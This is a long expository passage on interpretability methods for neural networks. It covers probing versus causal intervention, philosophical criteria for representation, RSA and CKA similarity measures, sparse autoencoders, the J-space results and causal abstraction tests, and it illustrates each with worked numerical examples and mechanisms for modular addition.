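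More recent studies have also found information that probes can decode but that has little effect on behaviour. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined networks trained on sequences of balanced brackets. Probes could decode how deeply nested a position was, even on sequences unlike those in training, but erasing the directions the probes relied on had almost no effect on the networks' behaviour.

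*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines a probe whose direction was already known to affect a model's behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues told the model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements "True" or "False", and the probe read truth from its activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a limited number of directions from a list of 16,384. They ranked these directions by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Twelve directions appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but the other 88 in the probe's top 100 were not among the 100 to which the answer was most sensitive.

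They then removed sets of directions and counted how often the answer changed. Removing 16 directions that were on both lists changed 13 per cent of answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Removing directions that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent. On statements that Tiwari and colleagues had not used to choose the directions, the gap narrowed to 12.2 per cent against 8.5 per cent. Their preprint covers one main probe on one model, so the proportions may not carry over to other probes or models. Still, the results give fairly clear reason not to treat a probe's weights as a list of causes.

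### When an activation pattern represents something

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activation a representation. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding uses the word only for patterns of activation that help explain how a system performs a task. She proposes three conditions: the pattern must carry *information* about a property, the system must *use* that information to perform the task, and the pattern must be able to *misrepresent* the property.

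A probe can establish the first condition. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. For a yes-or-no property that is evenly split, H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 every time, its average loss is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. The remaining uncertainty cannot be greater than the loss, so the activations carry at least 0.85 bits. A better probe might find more, which is another reason why a failed probe proves little.

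Showing that a model uses a property requires an intervention. Harding requires the intervention to make every plausible decoder less certain of the property, leave other properties alone, and make the output worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If an intervention removes the information that the subject is singular, the two should become about equally likely. A switch to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were" would change the output but would not be evidence that the model had been using the removed information. Harding treats unexpected damage as a sign that the intervention disturbed something else, as happened when the researcher who wanted to erase v erased u.

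Misrepresentation helps explain errors. In Harding's invented example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, she would change the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, keep everything else the same, and see whether BERT rates the sentence as more acceptable. If it does not, the explanation fails, at least for the part of the network she changed.

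Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers conditions that overlap with Harding's but do not include misrepresentation. He also objects to tying representation to success. A traveller who holds a map of Toronto upside down gets lost reliably, but is still using the map. Harding tests for use by checking whether performance gets worse when the information is removed. By that test, this traveller would wrongly count as not using the map, because they might do better without it. An assessor can allow for this by accepting, as evidence of use, any change in behaviour that fits what the information is about.

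Both philosophers distinguish a representation's *content*, which is what it represents, from its *vehicle*, the part of the system that carries the content. In Othello, the content might be that a disc is mine, and the vehicle might be a direction in activation space. Machine-learning papers use "feature" for both. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* quotes a well-known paper that calls features "meaningful, understandable" parts of the network, but elsewhere uses the word for dog heads, which are things the network represents.

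An experiment can identify the vehicle of a representation without establishing what it represents. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 of the shared directions, 86 answers out of 800 changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. They interpret the directions as carrying a signal about truth, but the result would look much the same if the directions encoded the word the model was about to produce. The intervention shows that something in these directions pushes the model towards "True", but it doesn't establish whether they represent the truth of the statement.

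### What probes contribute to transparency

For functional transparency, a probe alone can rule out some algorithms. In the two exclusive-or networks discussed earlier, network A's middle layer has the activations (1, 0) both for a = 0, b = 1 and for a = 1, b = 0, so no probe on that layer can distinguish these two inputs. A probe on network B's middle layer can distinguish them, but it can't detect whether both bits are 1, as a probe on network A can, because two 0s and two 1s both give (0, 0). Probe results can therefore show which of the two networks is which. In a large network, ruling out an algorithm this way is less secure, because two activation vectors are rarely identical and a better probe might succeed where others failed.

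Positive results support weaker conclusions. The third network, whose output was 2 · max(0, a − b) − max(0, a) + max(0, b), also computes exclusive-or. A linear probe that adds the last two activations and checks whether the sum exceeds 1.5 always detects correctly whether both bits are 1. But raising both activations by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, because the network subtracts one and adds the other. A researcher who inferred from the probe that the network checks for two 1s, as network A does, would therefore be wrong. To identify the algorithm, she has to work out how the network combines its internal values and test that account by intervention.

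Structural transparency depends even more on interventions. A probe can suggest which layers to examine, but the Chameleon-7B results show that it may be a rough guide. If changing a direction alters the output as expected, the researcher knows one fact about how the network carries out its algorithm. To trace an error to its source, as Lesgourgues did in CAMB, she would still need to learn which weights produced the activations along that direction and which later weights respond to them.

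Probes don't improve a network's simulatability. A person working through a linear probe on 4,096 activations by hand, at five seconds a multiplication, would need nearly six hours and would get only the probe's prediction about one property. They would still have to calculate the activations first and the network's output afterwards. Interventions don't reduce this work either.

Probing can suggest an intuitive description of part of a network, such as "this direction encodes tense", and an intervention can test whether the description fits the part's role. But Lipton's criterion of decomposability covers every part, and a probe for one property describes at most a few directions and none of the individual weights. A single property may also be spread across many directions. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions before linear probes could no longer find the part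 of speech, and many of those directions presumably carried other information too.

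## Judging what relations between a model's features show

A probe tests for one property at a time. Structural transparency, in Creel's sense, also requires knowing how a program's parts work together, so researchers who want it have to study relations. They can measure which inputs produce similar activations in a layer, which layers resemble each other, and which directions in activation space lie close together or become active on the same inputs. These measurements all show similarity or coincidence, which alone may not reveal how the parts affect each other.

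### Comparing distances between activations

Neuroscientists use representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare systems that have little in common, such as a brain and a neural network. A researcher chooses some inputs, say 100 photographs, and records the activations at one layer for each. She calculates how dissimilar the activations are for every pair of photographs, which gives 4,950 numbers, and arranges these in a table with a row and a column for each photograph. Then she makes a second table for another layer or a brain region and correlates the entries of the two tables to get a similarity score. She doesn't have to match units between the systems, so they can differ in size and design.

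A researcher has to choose how to measure dissimilarity. Many use 1 minus the correlation between two activation patterns, and others use Euclidean (straight-line) distance. Suppose a layer's three units respond with (1, 2, 3) to an orange, (2, 4, 6) to a lemon and (3, 2, 1) to a bicycle.

| Pair | 1 − correlation | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Orange and lemon | 0 | 3.74 |
| Orange and bicycle | 2 | 2.83 |
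| Lemon and bicycle | 2 | 5.48 |

Correlation ignores the overall strength of a response, so the orange correlates most strongly with the lemon, whose pattern is the orange's doubled. The orange is closest to the bicycle in Euclidean distance, which does take strength into account.

Grujičić, in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, describes a case in which the choice of similarity measure changed a scientific conclusion. Ramírez and colleagues recorded activity in the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds to faces, while people looked at faces turned to five different angles. One hypothesis was that each neuron prefers a single angle, and the competing one was that neurons respond alike to mirror-image angles, such as 45 degrees left and 45 degrees right. The results favoured the first hypothesis when similarity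 was measured by correlation, but did not distinguish between the two when it was measured by Euclidean distance.

### Comparing layers with CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2019, compares two whole layers in one formula. The linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X is a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each input, a column for each unit, and each column's average subtracted. Y is the same table for the other layer. Each entry of XᵀY is the dot product of a column of X and a column of Y, so it is large when those two units rise and fall together. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing by the two terms in the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

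Linear CKA is closely related to RSA, because it can also be computed by comparing the two layers' tables of dot products between inputs. It equals 1 whenever one layer's activations are a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other's. This makes it useful for comparing networks that arrange the same information differently across their units, but it also means that two layers can score 1 while performing different computations.

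### Equal distances, different results

Suppose a layer with two units produces the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) for three inputs, and a second layer produces the same points rotated by 90 degrees anticlockwise. In both layers, the first two points are 1.41 apart and the third is 1 away from each of them. CKA and RSA with Euclidean distances both give a score of 1. Both layers then set negative values to zero, as the units in earlier examples do.

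| Input | First layer | After removing negatives | Rotated layer | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Q | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| R | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |

The first layer still distinguishes all three inputs. In the rotated layer, P and R have merged, and no later layer that receives only these activations can separate them. The two layers had the same geometry and went through the same operation. The results differ because the operation acts on each unit separately, so its effect depends on how the points lie relative to the units, which the distances between points do not show.

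CKA falls only to 0.79 after the negatives are removed. Anyone who read that score as "mostly the same" would miss that one layer can no longer distinguish two of its three inputs.

The network's next weights might rotate the points back before anything removes the negative values, in which case the two systems would behave identically. Finding out requires looking at the weights, which RSA and CKA leave out.

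Correlation-based distances would often change under a rotation, because they depend on how a pattern varies across the units, but they do not change with the pattern's overall strength. Grujičić argues more generally that every measure is unaffected by some changes, so many different arrangements of units can produce the same geometry. A matching score therefore does not show that individual units respond to the same things.

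### High scores between systems that work differently

The difficulty also arises with realistic data, not just in the artificial rotation example. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built two systems whose inner workings they knew exactly. The similarity of two inputs depended on the straight-line distance between them in the first system, and only on their directions from the origin in the second. The systems transform their inputs very differently, the first by mapping them into a space with infinitely many dimensions and the second by placing them on a circle.

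The two systems' geometries were highly correlated on a dataset of birds and bicycles but weakly on one of dogs and airplanes, though neither system had changed. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading match a mimic effect and the dependence on the chosen inputs a modulation effect.

A few invented points show how both can happen. Birds lie near (1, 3) and bicycles near (3, 1), about 2.83 apart and in different directions from the origin, so both systems separate them. Dogs lie near (1, 1) and airplanes near (3, 3), also about 2.83 apart but in the same direction, so the system that uses only direction cannot distinguish them. A researcher who tested only birds and bicycles would miss this difference between the systems.

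Dujmović and colleagues also use recorded brain data, and argue that misleading matches are plausible in practice because common image datasets have a hierarchical structure. Animals, for example, tend to resemble each other in many ways at once. Grujičić gives a likely instance, in which people recognise objects mainly by shape while many image-recognition networks rely on texture. Yet some of the networks known to rely on texture match the geometry of the human visual cortex as well as other networks do. If things with similar shapes usually have similar textures, a system that tracks shape and one that tracks texture will group photographs in much the same way.

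Grujičić concludes that RSA leaves the mechanism undetermined. Researchers who use correlation assume that the brain does not rely on the overall strength of a response to distinguish objects, while those who use Euclidean distance assume that it does. The same network therefore counts as an example of two incompatible mechanisms, and researchers rarely check which measure suits the task. As a partial check, she proposes testing whether networks with similar geometries also make similar mistakes on unusual images, such as silhouettes. She writes that the "gold standard" would be to intervene on the neurons and alter the geometry.

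Part of this argument concerns how scientists currently use RSA, and it would no longer apply if they established which measure is relevant. The problem with shape and texture would remain, because two systems can share a geometry under the relevant measure and still represent different properties.

### Comparisons within one model

Both papers are mainly about comparing networks with brains. Only some of these problems arise when someone compares two layers of the same network.

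Comparisons between layers depend just as much on the inputs. Two layers might look alike on birds and bicycles but different on dogs and airplanes, so a researcher should repeat the comparison on inputs that have some of the properties she cares about but not others.

The choice of measure also matters. A researcher studying a model can sometimes settle it by reading the software, but nobody has a comparable specification for the brain. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each layer adds its result to a running vector called the residual stream. Many transformers rescale this vector to a standard size before passing it to the next layer. The vector's original size then doesn't affect what that layer receives, which is a reason to compare directions instead of distances.

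The mimic effect takes a different form in neighbouring layers of a transformer. Their representations are highly similar because most of the residual stream passes from one layer to the next unchanged. This similarity doesn't show that the later layer did nothing important, since the small part that changed may determine the answer.

The greatest advantage of working within one model is that the experimenter can run the test Grujičić calls the gold standard. Altering chosen activations and rerunning the network is easy, unlike altering the geometry of a person's visual cortex.

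### More features than units

RSA and CKA treat a layer as a whole. To find relations among a layer's parts, researchers must first decide what the parts are. Single units are often poor candidates because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. It can do this because features can correspond to directions in activation space that share units.

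For example, two units can represent three properties if the properties' directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). One reads a property by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction and replacing a negative result with zero.

| Properties present | Activations | Reading for the three properties |
|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
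| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

A property that is present alone can be recovered perfectly, but two together weaken each other, and three cancel out. Superposition works only if properties are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover such directions. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses one to find kinds of text on which language models differ in performance, gives the encoder and decoder in essentially this form:

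- Encoder: f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)
- Decoder: x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers f, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list. Researchers call the autoencoder's own units *latents*. Each latent has a direction, given by its column of W₂, and is active when its entry in f is above zero. A common loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

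The first term is the reconstruction error. Without it, the autoencoder could produce sparse latent values that had lost the information in the activations. The second term penalizes using many latents or large values, and λ controls the size of the penalty. The autoencoder could reduce this penalty by shrinking f and enlarging W₂ to compensate, so implementations often fix the length of each latent's direction.

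Suppose an autoencoder for the two-unit layer uses the three directions above as its weights, with no constants and λ = 0.1. When only the first property is present, it rebuilds (1, 0) exactly and the loss is 0.1. When the first and second are present, its active latents are both 0.5, so it rebuilds the vector at half its length. The squared error is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.1, so the loss is 0.35.

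After training, the researcher looks at the inputs that activate each latent most and tries to describe what they have in common. She can then calculate the angle between any two latents' directions and count how often both are active on the same input. Neither relation is easy to interpret. In the example, the 120-degree angles come from fitting three directions into a plane and would be the same whatever the three properties were.

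Co-occurrence can also make two features look like one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no autoencoder can reliably separate them by reconstruction without further assumptions. Suppose one property has the direction (1, 0) and another (0, 1), and every input has both or neither. The activations are then always (1, 1) or (0, 0), which fits a single property with the direction (1, 1) equally well. To distinguish these cases, the researcher needs inputs that have one property without the other.

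Merging properties can reduce the penalty even when they sometimes occur apart. In the three-property example, reconstructing the first two together exactly with separate latents incurs a penalty of 0.2, because each latent must have the value 1. One extra latent pointing towards (0.5, 0.87) gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of 0.1. If the combination is common, training may well produce that extra latent. It would describe a frequent pattern in the data but would not correspond to any of the three properties.

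### Whether autoencoders find the model's own parts

If sparse autoencoders uncovered a model's real parts, two trained on the same activations should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30 per cent of their features. Paulo and Belrose found the same kind of disagreement in three language models and on two datasets.

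Disagreement was lower for autoencoders with the penalty described above than for those with the newer TopK design, even at equal sparsity. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

The 30 per cent figure does not prove that the other 70 per cent are spurious, because a layer might have far more features than any one autoencoder has latents, and each run might find a different selection. Agreement between runs does not prove that a latent is a single real feature either, since two autoencoders with the same penalty could both merge the same features into one latent if those features often occur together.

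Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether an autoencoder finds a complete list of indivisible features. Using a method called stitching, they moved latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and found that the smaller one's list was incomplete. They also trained another autoencoder on the directions that an existing one had learned, and found that the larger autoencoder's latents were often combinations of latents from a smaller one. For example, a latent for red cars might decompose into one for red and one for cars.

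Incompleteness would explain part of the disagreement between Paulo and Belrose's runs. The finding that latents can be divided is more damaging, because it means researchers cannot reach the smallest parts simply by making the autoencoder larger. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for another method or choose the size that suits their task. Choosing a size to suit the task is sensible for practical work, but it would be an odd way to discover the parts of a program, because the answer would depend on the size of the autoencoder.

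Reconstruction error is a separate concern, because whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild is still present in the model, and later layers may use it. Researchers often report the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. But an autoencoder could capture nearly all the variance and still miss something essential if the model's most important computations use directions that account for little of it. Recent experiments suggest that this can happen.

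### Directions with small variance and large effects

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic described a set of directions that they had selected by their effects. They calculated how a small change in the residual stream at a given layer would alter the final layer's output at the same and later positions, and averaged this over 1,000 texts. The average gives one direction for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Adding a little of the "spider" direction, for instance, makes the model more likely to say "spider", now or later.

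The researchers use the term "J-space" for the vectors that can be built by combining a few of these directions. The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the contents of the J-space to thoughts a person can access, but structural transparency does not depend on this comparison.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction is active in the model's middle layers. When they swapped the "spider" component for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps redirected the answer in 70 per cent of 50 similar prompts.

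By itself, this shows only that the J-space can influence reasoning. To test whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activations, the researchers represented each unspoken concept without using the J-space, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They then split each average into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and swapped each part separately.

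| What they exchanged | Answers redirected, of 90 prompts |
|---|---|
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside it | 28% |
| The part outside it, holding the J-space fixed | 6% |

The part inside the J-space typically made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. The rest lost most of its effect when the researchers prevented it from changing the J-space, which suggests that it had acted through the J-space in later layers. A part's share of the variance is therefore a poor guide to its importance, at least for this kind of reasoning.

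The same paper contains a real counterpart to the rotation example. A transformer's attention heads copy information from one word position to another. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads that amplified the J-space directions strongly and kept them distinct from one another. As a control, they applied a random rotation to the whole set and looked for heads that did the same for the rotated directions. The best heads for the original directions scored much higher on both measures than the best heads for the rotated ones. Because the rotation preserved every length and angle, the difference had to come from how the directions fit the model's weights.

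These heads also affect the model's behaviour. In one test, the researchers inserted a concept into the activations and asked the model what it detected. Switching off the best 1 per cent of heads reduced correct reports from 54 to 9 per cent, while switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce them.

Gurnee and colleagues also used CKA to compare the geometry of the J-space directions at different layers. The layers fell into an early block covering about the first third of the model, a long middle block and a short final one. They acknowledge that this does not settle whether the early layers contain no concepts that the model could put into words, or contain them in a form that the method fails to read.

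They therefore ran a different experiment, in which they fed the model a mixture of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations changed gradually with the mixture. From about the start of the middle block, they switched sharply from one country to the other. This supports the boundary CKA had suggested but does not settle what the early layers contain.

### From similarity to structure

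Relations between features can reveal the order of a computation, which is the strongest reason for optimism. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The intermediate result 21 was the first to become the top-ranked number, 42 followed about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers. Interventions confirmed that the model depended on these values at those depths. These findings show something about how the network's parts work together that could not have been learned from the software or the answer.

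Similarity can also support firm negative conclusions. If two inputs have the same activations at a layer through which all later processing must pass, as P and R did after the rotation, the network cannot treat them differently afterwards.

The first objection is that these methods leave out a lot. Gurnee and colleagues admit that a list of active concepts such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model connects them. Their method misses concepts with no single-token name, and they do not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space. Exchanging one country for another redirected 42 of 48 answers about topics such as capitals and languages, but exchanging number words redirected none of 48 until they doubled the strength of the exchange. Some tasks also seem to bypass the J-space. When they exchanged "Spanish" for "French", the model named French as the language of a Spanish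 passage, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked.

The more basic objection is that similarity and co-occurrence are the wrong relations. In network A from the exclusive-or example, the second middle unit is active only when the first is at its strongest. The second unit cancels the first's effect on the output, but someone who saw only this pattern might guess that it reinforces the first. Changing only the output weights turned the same network into one for OR or AND, without changing the distances, angles or co-occurrences in its middle layer. To know which function the network computes and how, a person has to know what the output unit does with the two activations.

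This objection seems right. RSA, CKA and the angles between latents do not provide structural transparency by themselves, however accurately researchers measure them, though they can suggest which parts to examine. The structural knowledge in Gurnee and colleagues' work comes from exchanging components, switching off heads and checking how directions fit the weights. That knowledge is still partial, and they describe their measure of how strongly later layers amplify a direction as approximate because the true effect may depend on what else is in the activations. Other researchers try to capture the relations Creel has in mind more directly, by drawing graphs of causal influence between features.

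An assessor who hears that a model's features "form a structure" should therefore ask whether the same features appear with a different random start and a different autoencoder size, and whether the relations between them hold for other inputs. She should also ask how the model's predictions change when its activations are replaced with the autoencoder's reconstruction. If the predictions become much worse, the features leave out something the model uses.

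Sparse autoencoders come closer to Lipton's decomposability because many latents have a plain description. Gurnee and colleagues found latents for the first digit of a page range in a citation and for section headers in academic papers. But they warn that such features "do not necessarily carve" the model's representation space "at its joints". A description of a latent explains a part of the model only if the latent corresponds to one.

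An autoencoder also adds parameters that need explaining. The layer that Paulo and Belrose examined produces 4,096 numbers, so each latent needs 4,096 weights to take them as input and another 4,096 to rebuild them. With 131,000 latents, that is more than a billion new weights for a single layer of a model that has eight billion in total. Even a good description of every latent would not explain why any of the model's own weights has the value it does.

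## Testing a claim about how a network carries out its algorithm

Researchers can start by writing down an algorithm that the network might be using, instead of measuring similarities between activations. They decide which part of the network should hold each intermediate result, then swap the activations of those parts between runs on two inputs. If the network uses the algorithm, its output should match what the algorithm produces when the same intermediate results are swapped.

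### Swapping a part between two inputs

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose a researcher thinks that the network adds x and y first and then adds z, and that a certain group of units holds x + y. She runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records that group's activations. Then she runs it on (1, 2, 3) and, partway through, replaces the group's activations with the recorded ones. Without the swap, the network outputs 6. If the group holds x + y, the network now adds 9 and 3 and outputs 12.

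Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. One swap proves little, and this one is particularly weak because each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 larger than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3). The output would therefore also be 12 if the group held y + z or x + z. Taking the activations from (4, 6, 9) instead would give a different output for each of the three possibilities.

| What the swapped group holds | Output with (4, 5, 6) | Output with (4, 6, 9) |
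|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x alone | 9 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The full test therefore covers every pair of inputs. If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs.

Trained networks rarely pass every time, so researchers need a score. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

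IIA = (1/n²) · Σ [N(b, s) = A(b, s)]

Here n is the number of inputs. N(b, s) is the network's output for input b with the chosen part set to its value from input s, and A(b, s) is the algorithm's output for b with the matching intermediate value set the same way. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if not, and the sum runs over all n² ordered pairs of inputs.

A network can give the right answers and still fall short on this measure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* describes one that is correct on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. These combinations form 16 ordered pairs, and with two parts to swap, there are 32 possible swaps. Six go wrong, so the accuracy is 81.25 per cent.

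That score may overstate how well the claim is supported, because some swaps should leave the output unchanged. For example, if a network computes AND, swapping one of its two inputs changes the correct answer in only 4 of the 16 ordered pairs of inputs. Swapping a part that the network never used would leave the output unchanged, which is correct for the other 12 pairs, so that part would score 75 per cent. An assessor should ask for the score on only the swaps that should change the output, which Geiger and colleagues call impactful.

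The value to be swapped may also be spread over several units. Suppose two units hold x + y + z and x + y − z, and the network outputs the first. For the input (1, 2, 3) they hold 6 and 0, and for (4, 5, 6) they hold 15 and 3. Neither unit holds x + y, but their average does. If the researcher replaces the first input's average, 3, with the second's, 9, and leaves z at 3, the units become 12 and 6, and the network outputs 12 as predicted. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) makes such swaps possible by first rotating the activations, so that the swapped part can be a direction in activation space instead of a unit.

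### A test on a language model

Geiger and colleagues applied their method to BERT after training it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences came from templates and combined words such as "every", "no" and "not", as in "every silly professor sells not every book". BERT judged 88 per cent of the hardest test set correctly, compared with 46 per cent for an LSTM, an older type of network.

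The candidate algorithm compares matching phrases in the two sentences, works out how each pair of phrases is related, and combines these relations to reach a verdict on the whole sentences. Geiger and colleagues tested one relation at a time. They took 1,000 examples that the network had classified correctly and tried all million swaps at each of several places in the network. For each relation, they looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap worked in both directions. These groups contained a significant share of the examples for BERT and a far smaller share for the LSTM.

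Probes had detected the relation between the objects of the two sentences at nearly every place examined, but swaps worked at only a few, which is good evidence that swaps are the stricter test. The result for BERT is still limited, because Geiger and colleagues found the groups by looking at which swaps had succeeded. They claim only that BERT follows the algorithm within those groups, and there is no rule for telling whether a new sentence belongs to one.

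### A network that adds on a circle

The most complete account of a learned algorithm concerns a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a clock, where that number is 12, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network's number was 113, which gives 12,769 possible pairs, and it trained on 30 per cent of them. It memorised these quickly but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it learned to add those too. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking.

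Nanda and colleagues claim that the network turns each number into an angle. A number a becomes the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), which is a point on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. The network then combines the points for a and b according to two trigonometric identities:

- cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
- sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

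The result is the point for a + b. Angles past 360 degrees wrap around to the start of the circle, which gives the remainder automatically. On a clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90, so their points are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). The identities give (0.87, 0.5), which is at 30 degrees, the position of 1.

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

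The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. But with k = 1, an answer wrong by one would score 0.998, which leaves almost no room for error. The network avoids this by using five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adding their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer wrong by one scores about −2.

The evidence comes partly from the weights. Nanda and colleagues found that the weights from the network's 512 middle units to its output lie almost entirely along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle. The remainder is less than 0.55 per cent of those weights, measured by their overall size. When they projected the activations onto the ten directions, they recovered the terms in the identities. For k = 14, for example, the cosine direction gave 44.6 · cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 · sin(wa)sin(wb), whereas the two coefficients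 are equal in the exact identity. Across the ten directions, the exact identities accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variance.

Nanda and colleagues also found that, for 433 of the 512 individual units, a formula involving only one of the circles explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in activation. They then changed the network to test whether the formulas captured what mattered. Before these changes, the network's loss, which measures how little probability it gives the right answer, was close to zero.

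| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 units' activations with the fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the a + b terms in the middle units | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the five circles' components in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network did worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five circles also increased the loss considerably, but removing other frequencies did not.

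These tests remove or replace parts but do not swap them between inputs. Swapping all ten directions would reveal little, because they carry the complete sum and the network would give the other input's answer. Swapping one circle and leaving the other four alone would be more informative. The scores should then change by the amount the formula predicts.

Three of the changes improved the network's performance, which Nanda and colleagues take as confirmation of their account. The improvement does confirm it, but also shows that the network does something besides carrying out the algorithm, and that this slightly interferes with the algorithm. The account therefore explains why the network is right but would be a poor guide to any mistakes it made, though this hardly matters for a network that is almost never wrong.

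### Two accounts of the same networks

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with 59 instead of 113. They concluded that some use the algorithm just described, which they call the Clock, and that others use a different one, the Pizza. Their Pizza network could not vary its attention, the mechanism that copies information between positions, so it always gave both numbers equal weight.

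The Pizza algorithm also places the two numbers being added on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On a clock face, 10 and 3 add up to 1, and their midpoint lies on the line through the centre at 15 degrees. The numbers 5 and 8 also add up to 1, and their midpoint lies on the same line, on the other side of the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on. This fails for numbers opposite each other. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 have different sums, but the midpoint of both is the centre of the clock.

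Midpoints near the centre give weaker scores, so the Pizza's score for an answer contains an extra factor:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues could therefore test whether the score of the right answer depended on a − b. On their scale from 0 to 1, where a higher value means less dependence, the network without normal attention measured 0.17 and the one with it measured 0.85. In the network without normal attention, they also kept one circle at a time and compared the output scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 per cent, which might have seemed a decent fit to someone who had thought only of the Clock.

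With only one circle left, the network was right 32.8 per cent of the time and failed at particular values of a − b, as expected of the Pizza algorithm. With three circles, it was right 91.4 per cent of the time, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

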